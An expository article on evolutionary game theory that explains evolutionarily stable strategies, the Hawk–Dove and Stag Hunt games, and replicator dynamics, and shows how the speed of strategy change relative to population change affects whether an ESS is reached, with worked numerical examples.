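# Evolutionarily stable strategies and replicator dynamics: how the speed of adaptation relative to population change decides whether an ESS is reached

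## Strategies, population size and the two rates of change

Evolutionary game theory, a branch of theoretical biology, studies how traits spread when a trait's success depends on what the rest of the population does. John Maynard Smith and George Price founded it in 1973 with a paper on animal fighting, and economists have since used it to study human behaviour. Its central concept is the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), a strategy that, when nearly everyone uses it, does better than any rare alternative.

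The definition of an ESS describes a population that has already reached one. Whether a population will reach it is a separate question, because the mix of strategies and the number of individuals change at the same time. If population size affects payoffs, the ESS shifts while the population is still adapting to it. Whether the population reaches the ESS can then depend on whether the strategy mix or the population size changes faster.

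### The basic terms

A pure strategy is one fixed way of behaving, such as always fighting. An individual with a mixed strategy uses several pure strategies with fixed probabilities, such as fighting in 30% of contests. A population in which 30% of individuals always fight and 70% never do has the same average behaviour. The equations below describe this kind of population, in which each individual uses one pure strategy. The frequency x is the share of the population that uses a given strategy, and the population size N is the total number of individuals.

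A payoff is what an individual gains or loses on average from an encounter. In biology it is measured as fitness, which here means the per-head growth rate, or births minus deaths per individual per unit of time. If a hundred Hawks have ten offspring in a year and seven Hawks die, their fitness is 0.03 a year. Among people the payoff may be money or approval, which need not be related to births.

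At a Nash equilibrium, no individual can gain by changing strategy alone. Cressman and Apaloo (2016), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, treat the ESS as a Nash equilibrium that passes one further test, against alternatives that do equally well. Both definitions compare payoffs without describing change over time. An attracting state, by contrast, is one to which the system returns after a small disturbance, so identifying one requires a rule for how the population changes.

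### The Hawk–Dove game

In 1973, Maynard Smith and Price looked for an explanation at the level of the individual for why animals with dangerous weapons seldom fight to the death. The usual answer had been that all-out fighting would harm the species, according to Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*. Two animals contest a prize worth V. A Hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury, which lowers its payoff by C. A Dove retreats from a Hawk and shares the prize with another Dove. Each entry below is the average payoff to the animal named at the left.

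| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 |

Two Hawks are evenly matched, so each is equally likely to win the prize or be injured. If x is the frequency of Hawks and encounters are random, a Hawk earns x(V − C)/2 + (1 − x)V on average and a Dove earns (1 − x)V/2. The difference is (V − Cx)/2, so the Hawks' payoff relative to the Doves' falls as Hawks become more common, at a rate that depends on the injury cost.

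Some papers scale the payoffs differently. Křivan, Galanthay and Cressman (2018) double every payoff in *Beyond replicator dynamics*. This doesn't change how the strategies rank, but where payoffs are growth rates, it doubles the speed at which the mix of strategies changes.

This matrix does not include population size, but models can add it in several ways. Galanthay, Křivan and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of Aggression in Consumer-Resource Models*, make V proportional to the amount of food in the environment, so a larger population lowers V by eating more of the food. Křivan and colleagues allow for time that animals spend alone. In a sparse population partners are hard to find, so the payoffs from time alone matter more, and if those differ between Hawks and Doves, the equilibrium frequency shifts with N. Tarnita and Traulsen give the strategies different growth rates, r₁ and r₂,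 that are independent of the game. The advantage of one strategy over the other is then r₁ − r₂ plus N times the difference in game payoffs, so the game matters more in a larger population.

### Three ways in which the mix changes

The first biological models assumed that offspring inherit their parents' strategy, Hawk or Dove. The frequency of Hawks then changes only because one type outbreeds or outlives the other. Suppose Hawks multiply at 5% a year and Doves at 3%. The ratio of Hawks to Doves grows by about 2% a year, and Hawks take about twenty years to go from half of the population to three fifths. The difference in payoffs sets this speed, so a modeller cannot increase it without changing the payoffs. Galanthay and colleagues therefore have no separate speed parameter in their equations.

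Inherited change continues after the population stops growing, because newborns keep replacing the dead. In *The replicator dynamics for age structured populations*, Argasinski and Broom (2013) describe how newborns of every strategy in a full habitat compete for the places that dead adults leave, so the mix of strategies can change while the population size N stays constant.

Strategies can spread by imitation without any births. In a common version, described in *Nested replicator dynamics, nested logit choice, and similarity-based learning* (2024), at random times each individual may look at someone else and switch strategy. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) describes one such step: two individuals drawn at random compare payoffs and, if these differ, the one with the lower payoff copies the other with some probability. A Dove and a Hawk must meet before either can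 copy the other, and the chance of that is proportional to x(1 − x). The same factor appears under inheritance, so if the probability of copying is proportional to the payoff gap, imitation and inheritance lead to equations of the same form.

Revising a strategy and inheriting one differ in speed. If people reconsider their strategies once a week and a generation lasts twenty years, each person has about a thousand chances to switch in the time it takes for one generation to replace another. *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics* makes a related observation about cultural evolution and social learning, where selection among strategies happens almost as fast as the interactions themselves.

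Individuals can also switch strategies by responding to the conditions they find, without copying others. Křivan's *Population Games* considers consumers that divide their time between two food patches and move towards the better one. If they move fast enough, the current food densities determine their preference at any moment. Křivan also gives the real example of bacteria switching from glucose to lactose. A model that assumes bacteria switch at the time that maximises their growth predicted the observed switching times very well. Bacteria inherit the mechanism for switching, but can switch without any of them dying.

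According to Křivan, behaviour usually changes fastest, population size more slowly and evolved traits slowest. This is a sensible default, but inherited traits can change faster than population size when fitness differences are large and population size changes slowly.

### Two equations and a speed ratio

All three routes fit, at least roughly, into one pair of equations:

dx/dt = k x(1 − x) g(x, N)

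dN/dt = N h(x, N)

Here g is the payoff of the strategy with frequency x minus the payoff of its rival, and h is the per-head growth rate of the whole population. The factor x(1 − x) is largest when the two strategies are equally common and is zero when either is absent, because no one can inherit or copy an absent strategy. For the Hawk–Dove matrix above, with payoffs as growth rates and a death rate m from other causes, Galanthay and colleagues obtain g = (V − Cx)/2 and h = (V − Cx² − 2m)/2. Neither depends on N, so the frequency changes in the same way at any population size, and the population generally grows without limit or dies out.

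The ratio k is the rate of strategy change divided by the rate of population change. Under pure inheritance, with g and h both in units of growth, k equals 1. If fitness differences are only a hundredth of the rates that regulate population size, moving that factor of 1/100 from g into k lets k measure the actual ratio of the two speeds. Under imitation or switching, k depends on how often individuals reconsider their strategies and how strongly they respond.

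In *Evolution of Mobility in Predator-Prey Systems*, Xu, Cressman and Křivan (2014) use one such number for the prey and another for the predators, and describe each as that species' sensitivity to differences in fitness.

When k is large, the mix of strategies settles before the population size has changed much. The population size settles first when k is small, and then stays near the level that the current mix supports as the mix slowly changes. Time-scale separation simplifies both cases by treating the faster process as already finished while the slower one runs. At intermediate values of k, neither approximation is reliable, and the two equations have to be solved together.

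The template's factor x(1 − x) is a simplification for individual switching, because an animal that decides for itself does not need another to copy. The adjustment rule can also affect the outcome independently of its speed. Xu and colleagues hold predator and prey numbers fixed in a game where each side's best choice depends on the other's. The two frequencies circle their equilibrium for ever under the template's rule, but spiral into it if individuals lean towards their current best response.

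### Following the ESS and settling down

A population can "reach the ESS" in two senses: the mix of strategies can stay close, at each moment, to the ESS for the current population size, or the system can settle at a joint equilibrium where neither x nor N changes. A population can do one without the other, and the version of the Hawk–Dove game in Argasinski and Broom (2013), *Background fitness, eco-evolutionary feedbacks and the Hawk-Dove game*, is simple enough to show how.

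Winning a contest in this version yields offspring, and a fight between Hawks kills each of them with probability d. Newborns survive only if they find a free nest site, which happens with probability 1 − N/K. (The capital K is the carrying capacity and has nothing to do with the speed ratio.) With W offspring at stake and a background death rate m,

g = ½W(1 − dx)(1 − N/K) − dx

h = ½W(1 − dx²)(1 − N/K) − dx² − m

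Crowding lowers the value of winning, because most of the extra offspring die, but it doesn't reduce the harm from a fatal wound. With W = 4 and d = ½, the ESS is all Hawks up to half of carrying capacity. The share of Hawks at the ESS falls to two thirds at three quarters of capacity, and to one third at nine tenths.

When m = 2/15, the pair of equations has two attracting joint equilibria. One has one third Hawks at N = 0.9K. The other has all Hawks at an N of about 0.37K, where deaths in fights keep the population small enough for fighting to remain advantageous. Argasinski and Broom found the same arrangement in general form, with an unstable equilibrium between a stable mixture and a stable all-Hawk population.

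In this example, the population starts at a tenth of its carrying capacity, K, with equal numbers of Hawks and Doves. The factor k scales how fast the mix of strategies changes relative to population size. It is 1 in Argasinski and Broom's equations, but here it can vary. With k = 100, Hawks exceed 99% before the population has grown by a fifth. The population then rises to 0.37K and stops. With k = 0.01, the population grows to about 0.85K while the mix hardly changes. The habitat is by then so crowded that about half is too high a share for Hawks, and their share drifts down to one third.

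The fast population follows the ESS for its current size almost throughout. The slow one is far from it during early growth, when the ESS is all Hawks and half the animals are still Doves. Both eventually come to rest at an ESS for their final size, and the speed ratio k determines which one. Changing k does not move the equilibria, because multiplying g by k does not change where g is zero. It can change the route and, in other games, whether a given equilibrium is attracting.

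A population may also adapt quickly and never settle. In *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020) couple a two-strategy game to the state of an environment, such as a fish stock, rather than to population size. Their speed parameter is the environment's rate of change relative to that of the strategies, so a higher value means relatively slower adaptation, the opposite of k. They found lasting cycles only when this parameter was below a critical value, meaning that strategies changed fast enough relative to the environment, and then only for some payoffs.

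On a graph of x against N, the states where g is zero form one curve and those where h is zero form another. *Nullclines, Subnullclines and the Asymptotic and Transient Attractors in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2026) uses their standard names, the frequency and density nullclines. Mixed joint equilibria lie where the two cross. How closely a population follows either nullcline on the way there depends on speed, and inheritance does not lead to the same result in every case. In Argasinski and Broom's simulations, all with k = 1, crowded populations tended to approach the density nullcline and move along it, while sparse ones stayed nearer the frequency nullcline. Where numbers were growing rapidly, they "chased" their equilibrium value and did not "trace" it.

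Even a long standstill is weak evidence that a population has settled. In the example above, raising the background death rate from 0.133 to just over 0.172 separates the two curves, so the mixed equilibrium disappears, but the curves still pass very close to each other. *Instant cost and delayed reward* (2026), which analyses a closely related Hawk–Dove model, describes the gap as a narrow channel where populations stay for a long time before moving on. An observer during that period would see a steady mixture of Hawks and Doves, although the population in the example is on its way to being all Hawks.

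## The static test of an evolutionarily stable strategy

The payoff comparison behind the ESS comes from *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973), a study of restrained fighting. In many snake species, for example, rival males wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks do not strike an opponent that exposes its unprotected side.

### From a table of contests to a definition

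Maynard Smith and Price began by simulating contests between five strategies on a computer. A Hawk always uses dangerous tactics, while a Mouse never does and flees as soon as its opponent does. A Bully attacks but backs down if its opponent keeps hitting back. A Retaliator fights harmlessly unless attacked. A Prober-Retaliator also does this, but it occasionally tries a dangerous move and keeps attacking if its opponent doesn't retaliate. A win earned 60 points and a serious injury subtracted 100, with small adjustments for scratches and time saved. They ran 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings.

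In a population made up almost entirely of Hawks, nearly every opponent is a Hawk. Against Hawks, other Hawks averaged −19.5 points, while Mice averaged 19.5 and Bullies 4.9, so Hawk is not an ESS. Retaliators averaged 29.0 against each other, and no other strategy did better against them, although Mice did equally well.

That tie has consequences. Nothing stops Mice from becoming more common by chance in a population of Retaliators, and probing pays against Mice. Once Mice exceed 7% of the population, Prober-Retaliators do better than Retaliators. A definition therefore has to deal with ties, and the one that Maynard Smith and Price give later in the same paper does so. Write E(J, I) for the average payoff to an individual using strategy J against an opponent using I. Strategy I is an ESS if, for every other strategy J,

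1. E(I, I) ≥ E(J, I), and
2. if E(I, I) = E(J, I), then E(I, J) > E(J, J).

The first condition covers contests against residents, which make up most of a rare mutant's contests. The second applies when a mutant does exactly as well as the residents in those contests. Such a mutant can become more common by drift until mutants often meet each other, and residents must then do better against mutants than mutants do against each other. Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator an ESS, but it narrowly fails their own definition. All four pairings of Retaliator and Mouse have an average payoff of 29.0, so the two strategies tie on both conditions.

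The other form of the definition describes an invading group. In the version of Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, a small share ε of the population switches to J, and I is an ESS if the users of J then earn less on average than everyone else, provided ε is small enough. With random encounters, a share 1 − ε of everyone's opponents use I and a share ε use J. The residents' advantage is therefore

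(1 − ε)[E(I, I) − E(J, I)] + ε[E(I, J) − E(J, J)].

If the first bracket is positive, it outweighs the second whenever ε is small. If it is zero, the second bracket must be positive. If it is negative, a small enough group of mutants does better than the residents. These are the two payoff conditions, so the two forms agree for any game with a payoff matrix.

The argument relies on each payoff being an average over opponents, which makes the advantage linear in ε. If fitness depends on the population's composition in a more complicated way, the two payoff conditions can be too weak, and the condition on a small invading share is safer.

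The formula also shows how small the invading group must be for an ESS to resist it. If the first bracket is positive and the second negative, the advantage changes sign at some value of ε, which Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, call the invasion barrier. A group larger than this can displace the ESS.

### Solving the Hawk–Dove game

In the simpler game with only Hawk and Dove, neither pure strategy is an ESS when V is less than C, because a lone Hawk does better than the Doves around it and a lone Dove does better than the Hawks around it. Any ESS must therefore be mixed.

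Let p be the probability that an individual plays Hawk. Against an opponent who plays Hawk with probability p, Hawk earns (V − Cp)/2 more than Dove. If this difference were positive, a mutant that always played Hawk would do better than the residents, and if it were negative, a mutant that always played Dove would. The difference must therefore be zero, so p = V/C. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, reach this result and then check it against an arbitrary mutant. They need this check because every mutant earns the same as the residents against an opponent who plays Hawk with probability V/C, so the first condition cannot rule any of them out.

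The second condition has to settle the matter. Let the mutant play Hawk with probability q. Against this mutant, Hawk earns (V − Cq)/2 more than Dove, and the resident plays Hawk more often than the mutant by V/C − q. Multiplying the two gives the resident's advantage:

E(I, J) − E(J, J) = (V/C − q)(V − Cq)/2 = C(V/C − q)²/2.

The squared term is positive unless q equals V/C, so the mixture is an ESS. With V = 2 and C = 4, the ESS plays Hawk half the time. A mutant that plays Hawk 80% of the time earns 0.5 against a resident, the same as a resident earns against another resident. Against a mutant, a resident averages −0.1 and another mutant averages −0.28. The difference of 0.18 agrees with the formula, 2 × (0.5 − 0.8)².

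If V is at least as large as C, the ESS is to always play Hawk. The ESS does not give the population its highest average payoff in either case. With V = 2 and C = 4, individuals average 0.5 at the ESS but would average 1 if they all played Dove.

Maynard Smith and Parker add that a strategy is an ESS only relative to a specified set of alternatives. Suppose animals can tell which of them arrived first, and a mutant plays Hawk when it arrived first and Dove when it arrived second. With the same V and C, animals that follow this rule average 1 against each other, because one takes the prize and neither is injured. An animal that ignores the order of arrival and plays Hawk half the time averages only 0.5 against them, so the mixture is no longer an ESS once the alternatives include this rule.

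### Games with two ESSs, and games with none

The reverse convention, under which the latecomer fights and the first arrival retreats, also passes the test with the same payoffs. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) cites an experiment by Hans Kummer on hamadryas baboons that fits the first convention. Kummer left a male with an unfamiliar female for fifteen minutes, then let in a second male who had been watching. The second male avoided a fight. When Kummer repeated the experiment with another female and swapped the males' roles, the male who had kept the first female gave way. A difference in strength therefore cannot explain both results.

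Coordination games have two ESSs without any such cue. In the Stag Hunt, as described in Sandholm's survey *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2007), a hunter can always catch a hare but catches a stag only if the partner hunts stag too. Suppose a hare is worth 2 and a stag is worth 3 to each hunter. Switching to hare in a population of stag hunters lowers a hunter's payoff from 3 to 2, and switching to stag in a population of hare hunters lowers it from 2 to 0, so both pure strategies are ESSs. Hunting stag has the higher payoff only while more than two thirds of the population does it. The invasion barrier is therefore one third for a population of stag hunters and two thirds for a population of hare hunters, which makes hunting hare harder to displace even though its payoff is lower.

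When two thirds of the population hunts stag, the two strategies earn the same, so hunting stag with probability two thirds is a Nash equilibrium. It isn't an ESS, because a few extra hunters of either kind make their own strategy the better choice. The mixture meets the first payoff condition, which by itself defines a Nash equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, but it fails the second. If every alternative does strictly worse against the residents, as in the two pure equilibria of the Stag Hunt, the second condition doesn't apply and the equilibrium is an ESS.

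Maynard Smith and Parker report that in 1975 Gale and Eaves found another ESS among the five strategies of 1973, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies. With the payoffs from the original simulation, the mixture is about 58% Hawks. It earns about 20.4 on average and a Mouse earns 19.5 against it, so it resists invasion by only a small margin. This considerably weakens Maynard Smith and Price's conclusion that the simulation showed "emphatically the superiority" of limited war, because the same payoffs can sustain a population in which more than half of the animals always fight dangerously. Maynard Smith and Parker think the behavior of the ancestral species determines which of the two ESSs evolves.

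Other games have no ESS. In rock–paper–scissors, each pure strategy loses to another, so none can be an ESS. The only Nash equilibrium is to play each with probability one third. Let a win be worth w, a loss −l and a tie 0. Every mutant earns the same against this mixture as the mixture earns against itself, so the second condition again determines whether the mixture is an ESS. Against a mutant that always plays rock, the mixture wins, loses and ties equally often and averages (w − l)/3, while two such mutants tie and earn 0.

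In the standard game w equals l, so both averages are zero. The mixture fails the second condition, which requires "greater than", but meets the weaker version with "at least as great as", so it is neutrally stable and not an ESS. Making w slightly larger than l makes the mixture an ESS, and making w slightly smaller lets the rock player invade. The standard game is exactly on the boundary between these cases, which is a reason not to rely much on it as a model of real animals.

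John Haigh proved, in an appendix to Maynard Smith's 1974 paper, that every game with two pure strategies has an ESS unless the choice between them never affects payoffs. The first strategy's payoff minus the second's is a linear function of the first's frequency. If either strategy does better than the other when everyone uses it, it is an ESS. If neither does, this difference must fall as the first becomes more common and reach zero at a mixture, which is then the ESS. The argument fails for games with three strategies, and Haigh constructed one that has no ESS and is not a borderline case. When Maynard Smith simulated a population playing a game of this sort, it cycled without reaching an equilibrium.

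### A strategy or a state

So far every individual has used the mixed ESS itself, so the term means an evolutionarily stable strategy. A population can instead be a mixture of fixed types, such as lifelong Hawks and lifelong Doves. Biologists call its composition an evolutionarily stable state if selection restores it after a small disturbance. With two pure strategies, the same mixtures are stable under both definitions, but with three they can differ.

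Taylor and Jonker give an example with three fixed types in the proportions 15 : 11 : 9. An invading group of types 1 and 2 in the ratio 18 : 17 has a slightly higher average payoff than the rest of the population, so the mixture fails the ESS test. But within the group, type 2's advantage over type 1 is about seventy times the group's advantage over everyone else, so the 18 : 17 ratio soon breaks down. The population then circles back to the original mixture, which is stable under the replicator equation despite failing the ESS test.

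If each mutant instead played the first two strategies with probabilities 18/35 and 17/35, there would be no ratio between types to break down, and the mutant would spread. So whether failing the test matters depends on what individuals can inherit. Maynard Smith and Parker add that in sexual species, recombination reshuffles genes every generation, so the genetics may be unable to maintain the distribution of behaviour that an ESS requires. Their simulations suggested that the population then gets as close to the ESS as its genetic system allows.

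### When payoffs depend on population size

Neither payoff condition includes the population size, N. If the value of the prize changes with N, the test applies separately at each size, and the ESS proportion of Hawks is V(N)/C, capped at 1. Suppose that C = 4 and V = 6(1 − N/K), where K is the population size at which the prize becomes worthless. The ESS is then all Hawks up to a third of K, half Hawks at two thirds of K, and 15% Hawks at nine tenths of K. Between a third of K and K, each increase of one hundredth of K lowers the ESS by 1.5 percentage points. If a population grows by that much in a year, its proportion of Hawks must fall by 1.5 percentage points that year to stay at the ESS.

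V need not fall as the population grows. Maynard Smith measures the value of a territory by the difference between breeding there and breeding in the next best place. If crowding fills the alternatives first, the loser has to breed somewhere worse, so V rises with N and the curve slopes the other way.

A test at fixed N also leaves out the effect that invaders can have on N, and through it on the payoffs. An example is the nest-site game of Argasinski and Broom, in which fights between Hawks can kill. With the numbers used earlier (W = 4, d = ½ and m = 2/15), the game has a joint equilibrium with 80% Hawks and the population at two thirds of carrying capacity. At that population size the mixture is an ESS. If the share of Hawks rises to 85% and N stays fixed, Hawks earn 0.042 less than Doves. But more Hawks also cause more deaths. Once the population has shrunk to the size that 85% Hawks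 can support, about 0.61 of carrying capacity, nest sites are easier to find and Hawks earn 0.020 more than Doves. The share of Hawks then rises further, and the population moves away from the ESS.

A definition for populations of changing size has to take this response into account. Ross Cressman and Dash published a density-dependent version of the ESS in 1987, where density is the number of individuals in a given area. *Frequency- and density-dependent selection* develops the concept for two strategies, both in populations where offspring copy a parent's strategy and in sexual populations where one gene with two variants affects survival. In *Evolutionary Stable Strategies Depending on Population Density* (1990), Cressman proved that a density-dependent ESS is dynamically stable in two-strategy games. The mixture with 80% Hawks therefore cannot be a density-dependent ESS, even though it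 is an ESS at its own population size. Cressman also proved this stability for games with any number of strategies if the two contestants always receive equal payoffs, but only conjectured it for games with more than two strategies in general.

### Arrival and time

A population of hare hunters will not reach the stag ESS through a few mutants, however good the stag equilibrium is. Maynard Smith and Parker describe a contest of endurance in which the owner of a territory has more to gain than the intruder. It can be an ESS for owners to persist and intruders to give way, or for the reverse, but a population that starts out ignoring ownership evolves towards the first. For traits that vary continuously, such as body size, some ESSs lack a separate property called convergence stability, so a population evolving by small steps moves away from them.

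The payoff conditions also do not determine how long selection takes. In the same Hawk–Dove game, with V = 2 and C = 4, payoffs can be treated as growth rates per year. If a population of lifelong Hawks and lifelong Doves strays slightly from half and half, selection halves the deviation in about 1.4 years. If instead every resident plays Hawk half the time, and 1% of the population are mutants that play Hawk 80% of the time, selection needs about 560 years to halve the mutants' share. It takes this long because mutants do worse than residents only against other mutants, which they rarely meet at this frequency.

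## The replicator equation when population size plays no part

In 1978 Taylor and Jonker gave a rule for how frequencies change in games with any number of strategies, and Schuster and Sigmund named it the replicator equation in 1983. It is simplest when payoffs depend only on strategy frequencies. In that case, an ESS attracts nearby populations whether they adapt quickly or slowly, unless a large part of the population changes at once.

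### From growth rates to frequencies

Taylor and Jonker start from exponential growth. Each individual uses one strategy for life and passes it on to its offspring. If nᵢ individuals use strategy i and their per-head growth rate is rᵢ, then

dnᵢ/dt = rᵢnᵢ.

Adding these equations over all strategies gives dN/dt = r̄N, where r̄ is the average growth rate. The frequency xᵢ is nᵢ/N, and a ratio grows at the rate of its numerator minus the rate of its denominator. The frequency therefore grows at the per-head rate rᵢ − r̄. Taking the payoff Fᵢ as the growth rate gives the replicator equation:

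dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄).

With two strategies, F₁ − F̄ equals (1 − x)(F₁ − F₂), which is why the earlier equation for dx/dt contains the factor x(1 − x).

If something unrelated to the game, such as the weather or the food supply, adds the same amount b to every strategy's growth rate, the average rises by b too. The difference between each strategy's growth rate and the average therefore stays the same. In the Hawk–Dove game with V = 2 and C = 4, when 80% of the population are Hawks, Hawks earn −0.4, Doves earn 0.2 and the average is −0.28, so the population is shrinking. With b = 0.5 the three rates become 0.1, 0.7 and 0.22, and the population is growing. The Hawks' share falls at a per-head rate of 0.12 a year in both cases.

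The term b can depend on population size. If crowding lowers every strategy's growth rate equally, it can stop the population from growing, but the frequencies at every moment are the same as they would be without crowding. Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that a bonus can also depend on the opponent's strategy, as long as every strategy receives the same bonus against that opponent. This means adding a constant to a column of the payoff table.

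Multiplying the right-hand side by a common factor, as doubling the Hawk–Dove payoffs did earlier, changes the speed but not the path. Zeeman (1980), in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, makes the same point about Maynard Smith's suggested version, which divides the right-hand side by the average payoff. Some growth limits, such as the crowding in the nest-site game, neither cancel nor act as a common factor.

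### Why an ESS attracts

Taylor and Jonker proved that every regular ESS is attracting. An ESS is regular if it meets two conditions slightly stricter than those that define an ESS. First, any strategy that the ESS leaves out must earn strictly less than the strategies in use. Second, among the strategies in use, a small group that departs from the ESS proportions must be at a disadvantage proportional to its size. Nearly every ESS is regular, because a tiny change in payoffs removes the exceptions.

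Their proof approximates the equation near the ESS by a linear one. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund (1979), in *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, gave a shorter proof that doesn't need regularity. It follows a single quantity that changes in one direction along every path near the ESS. In its modern form this quantity is the relative entropy,

D = Σ xᵢ* ln(xᵢ*/xᵢ),

where xᵢ* is the frequency of strategy i at the ESS. D is zero when the population is at the ESS and positive everywhere else. Baez and Pollard (2015), in *Relative Entropy in Biological Systems*, interpret it as the information that the population has "left to learn".

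Only the xᵢ change over time, so the replicator equation gives

dD/dt = −Σ xᵢ*(Fᵢ − F̄) = −[E(x*, x) − E(x, x)].

The first term in the bracket is the average payoff of a group in the ESS proportions when it faces the current population. The second is the average payoff of the population itself. To see why the first is larger near an ESS, divide the current population into a large part in the ESS proportions and a small part made up of invaders. By the definition of an ESS, the large part earns more than the invaders, so it also earns more than the average of the two. D therefore keeps falling until the population reaches the ESS. (One limit on the size of the small part has to work for every kind of invader, and in games with a payoff matrix there is such a limit.)

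In the population with 80% Hawks, D is 0.223 and falls at a rate of 0.18 a year. In the second payoff condition, 0.18 was also the resident's advantage over a mutant that plays Hawk 80% of the time. So in this game the second condition settles ties and also gives the rate at which D falls.

This argument covers populations close to the ESS, but it extends to distant ones if the ESS is interior, that is, if it uses every available strategy. All strategies then earn the same against the ESS, so the bracket is quadratic in the deviation from it. Doubling a deviation multiplies the bracket by four without changing its sign, so if D falls near the ESS it falls everywhere. Zeeman concludes that an interior ESS attracts every population in which all the strategies are present, and that no other state can then be attracting.

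An ESS that leaves out some strategies is not guaranteed to be globally stable. In the Stag Hunt, both pure strategies are regular ESSs, and each attracts only the populations on its own side of the two-thirds mark. Taylor and Jonker's closing remark that a regular ESS in a game with a payoff matrix is globally stable is therefore too strong.

If the bracket is always zero, D never changes. This happens in standard rock–paper–scissors, where the population circles the equal mixture forever. Two species that play against each other can also circle this way.

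### Attracting mixtures that are not ESSs

The 15 : 11 : 9 mixture in the previous section is attracting but is not an ESS. It is one case of a more general example in which Taylor and Jonker vary a, the payoff type 2 earns against its own type.

| | Against type 1 | Against type 2 | Against type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type 1** | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| **Type 2** | 5 | a | 0 |
| **Type 3** | 1 | 4 | 3 |

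Setting the three payoffs equal gives an equilibrium with the types in the proportions (17 − 2a) : 11 : (8 + a). All three are positive when a is between −8 and 8.5, and a = 1 gives 15 : 11 : 9.

Let type 1 exceed its equilibrium frequency by u and type 2 by v, so that type 3 falls short by u + v. Putting these deviations into the formula for relative entropy gives

dD/dt = −(u − v)² + av².

Harper (2009) proves in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* that an interior state is an ESS exactly when D falls along all nearby paths. If a is negative, D falls for every deviation, so the mixture is an ESS. If a is positive, D rises whenever types 1 and 2 are too common by the same amount, so the mixture is not an ESS. It is also not an ESS at a = 0, because D then stays constant if u equals v.

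A temporary rise in D need not keep the population away. Near the equilibrium, two numbers called eigenvalues describe how small deviations grow, shrink or rotate. Their product is positive for every a in the range, so the equilibrium is attracting if their sum is negative and repelling if it is positive. The sum is the average payoff that individuals would earn by meeting only their own type, minus the average they earn in the mixed population:

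(58 + 10a)/(36 − a) − (85 + a)/(36 − a) = −9(3 − a)/(36 − a).

This is negative when a is below 3. For values of a from 0 up to 3, the mixture is therefore attracting but not an ESS. With a = 1, a population near the mixture circles it about once every 5.9 units of time, and each circuit reduces its distance from the mixture to about 22% of what it was. D rises during part of the circuit but falls by more during the rest.

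Zeeman showed that at a = 3 the population follows a closed loop around the mixture, and the size of the loop depends on where the population started. For a between 3 and 4, all other populations spiral away from the mixture towards the edges of the triangle of possible mixtures, where at least one type is absent. These results corrected Taylor and Jonker, who thought that the mixture was still attracting at a = 3 and that just above 3 the population would settle into a small, stable cycle around it.

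Zeeman also found an example with two attracting states. Its payoff rows are (0, 6, −4), (−3, 0, 5) and (−1, 3, 0). An equal mixture of the three types is attracting but is not an ESS, while a population of type 1 alone is an ESS. The starting frequencies determine which of the two a population reaches. Zeeman applied the same equations to molecules that help each other multiply, where adding three chemicals in the wrong order can leave only one surviving.

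An attracting state must be a Nash equilibrium, since otherwise a rare strategy with a higher payoff would spread. *Periodic orbits in deterministic discrete-time evolutionary game dynamics* (2022) notes that it must also be an ESS in two-strategy games, but not necessarily in games with more strategies.

Hofbauer and Sigmund cite a theorem of Cressman's about populations in which individuals inherit mixed strategies. If the population's average strategy starts close enough to an ESS, it converges to the ESS whatever mixed types are present, as long as some combination of those types averages to the ESS. No other strategy has this property.

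### How long the approach takes

For the Hawk–Dove game, the replicator equation with the speed ratio k included is

dx/dt = (kC/2) x(1 − x)(x* − x), where x* = V/C.

Close to the ESS, x(1 − x) is nearly x*(1 − x*), so the gap shrinks at the rate kCx*(1 − x*)/2. With V = 2, C = 4 and k = 1, the rate is 0.5 a year, which gives the halving time of about 1.4 years mentioned earlier. If V is 0.2, the ESS has 5% Hawks and the rate drops to 0.095, so the gap takes 7.3 years to halve. The approach is slower because the less valuable prize leaves few Hawks for selection to act on.

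A population takes longer to approach the ESS than the rate near the ESS suggests, because a rare strategy starts from small numbers. In the equation's solution for V = 2 and C = 4, a population that starts with 1% Hawks takes 4.3 years to reach 25%, 7.8 years to reach 45% and 11.0 years to reach 49%. The share of Hawks keeps getting closer to 50% but never reaches it exactly.

Raising k to 10 divides all these times by ten, and lowering it to 0.1 multiplies them by ten. In both cases the population passes through the same frequencies in the same order. Because common growth terms cancel, N can double or halve on the way without moving the ESS. In continuous time, slow adaptation therefore delays reaching the ESS in these games but cannot prevent it.

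Replacing inheritance with another rule often has a similar effect near the ESS. Hofbauer and Sigmund report another result of Cressman's, which covers smooth rules under which strategies with higher payoffs always grow faster. Under mild conditions, these rules produce the replicator motion multiplied by a constant near an equilibrium, so changing the rule there amounts to changing k. Farther away, the rule can matter more. Cressman and Apaloo describe rules of this kind for a version of rock–paper–scissors with an interior ESS, under which some populations spiral out to a lasting cycle instead of reaching the ESS.

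### When a whole generation changes at once

Many insects and annual plants have separate generations: the parents reproduce and die before their offspring do the same. Let each user of strategy i leave c + Fᵢ offspring on average, where the background c is the same for everyone. If xᵢ′ is the frequency in the next generation,

xᵢ′ = xᵢ(c + Fᵢ)/(c + F̄), so xᵢ′ − xᵢ = xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄)/W.

Here W = c + F̄ is the factor by which the population grows in a generation. The background c cancels in the numerator, as it does in continuous time, but remains in the denominator, so frequencies change less per generation when the background is larger.

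If the same fraction of every strategy's offspring die, the numerator and denominator are multiplied by the same factor, which cancels. A population with W = 5 can stay the same size if four fifths of all newborns die regardless of strategy. In the following calculation, W is the growth factor before such deaths.

Taylor and Jonker used a version of rock–paper–scissors to show that separate generations can destabilise an ESS. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie −e, where e is a small positive number. Because two players of the same type tie and each lose a little, the equal mixture of the three strategies is an interior ESS. In continuous time, every population that contains all three strategies spirals into it.

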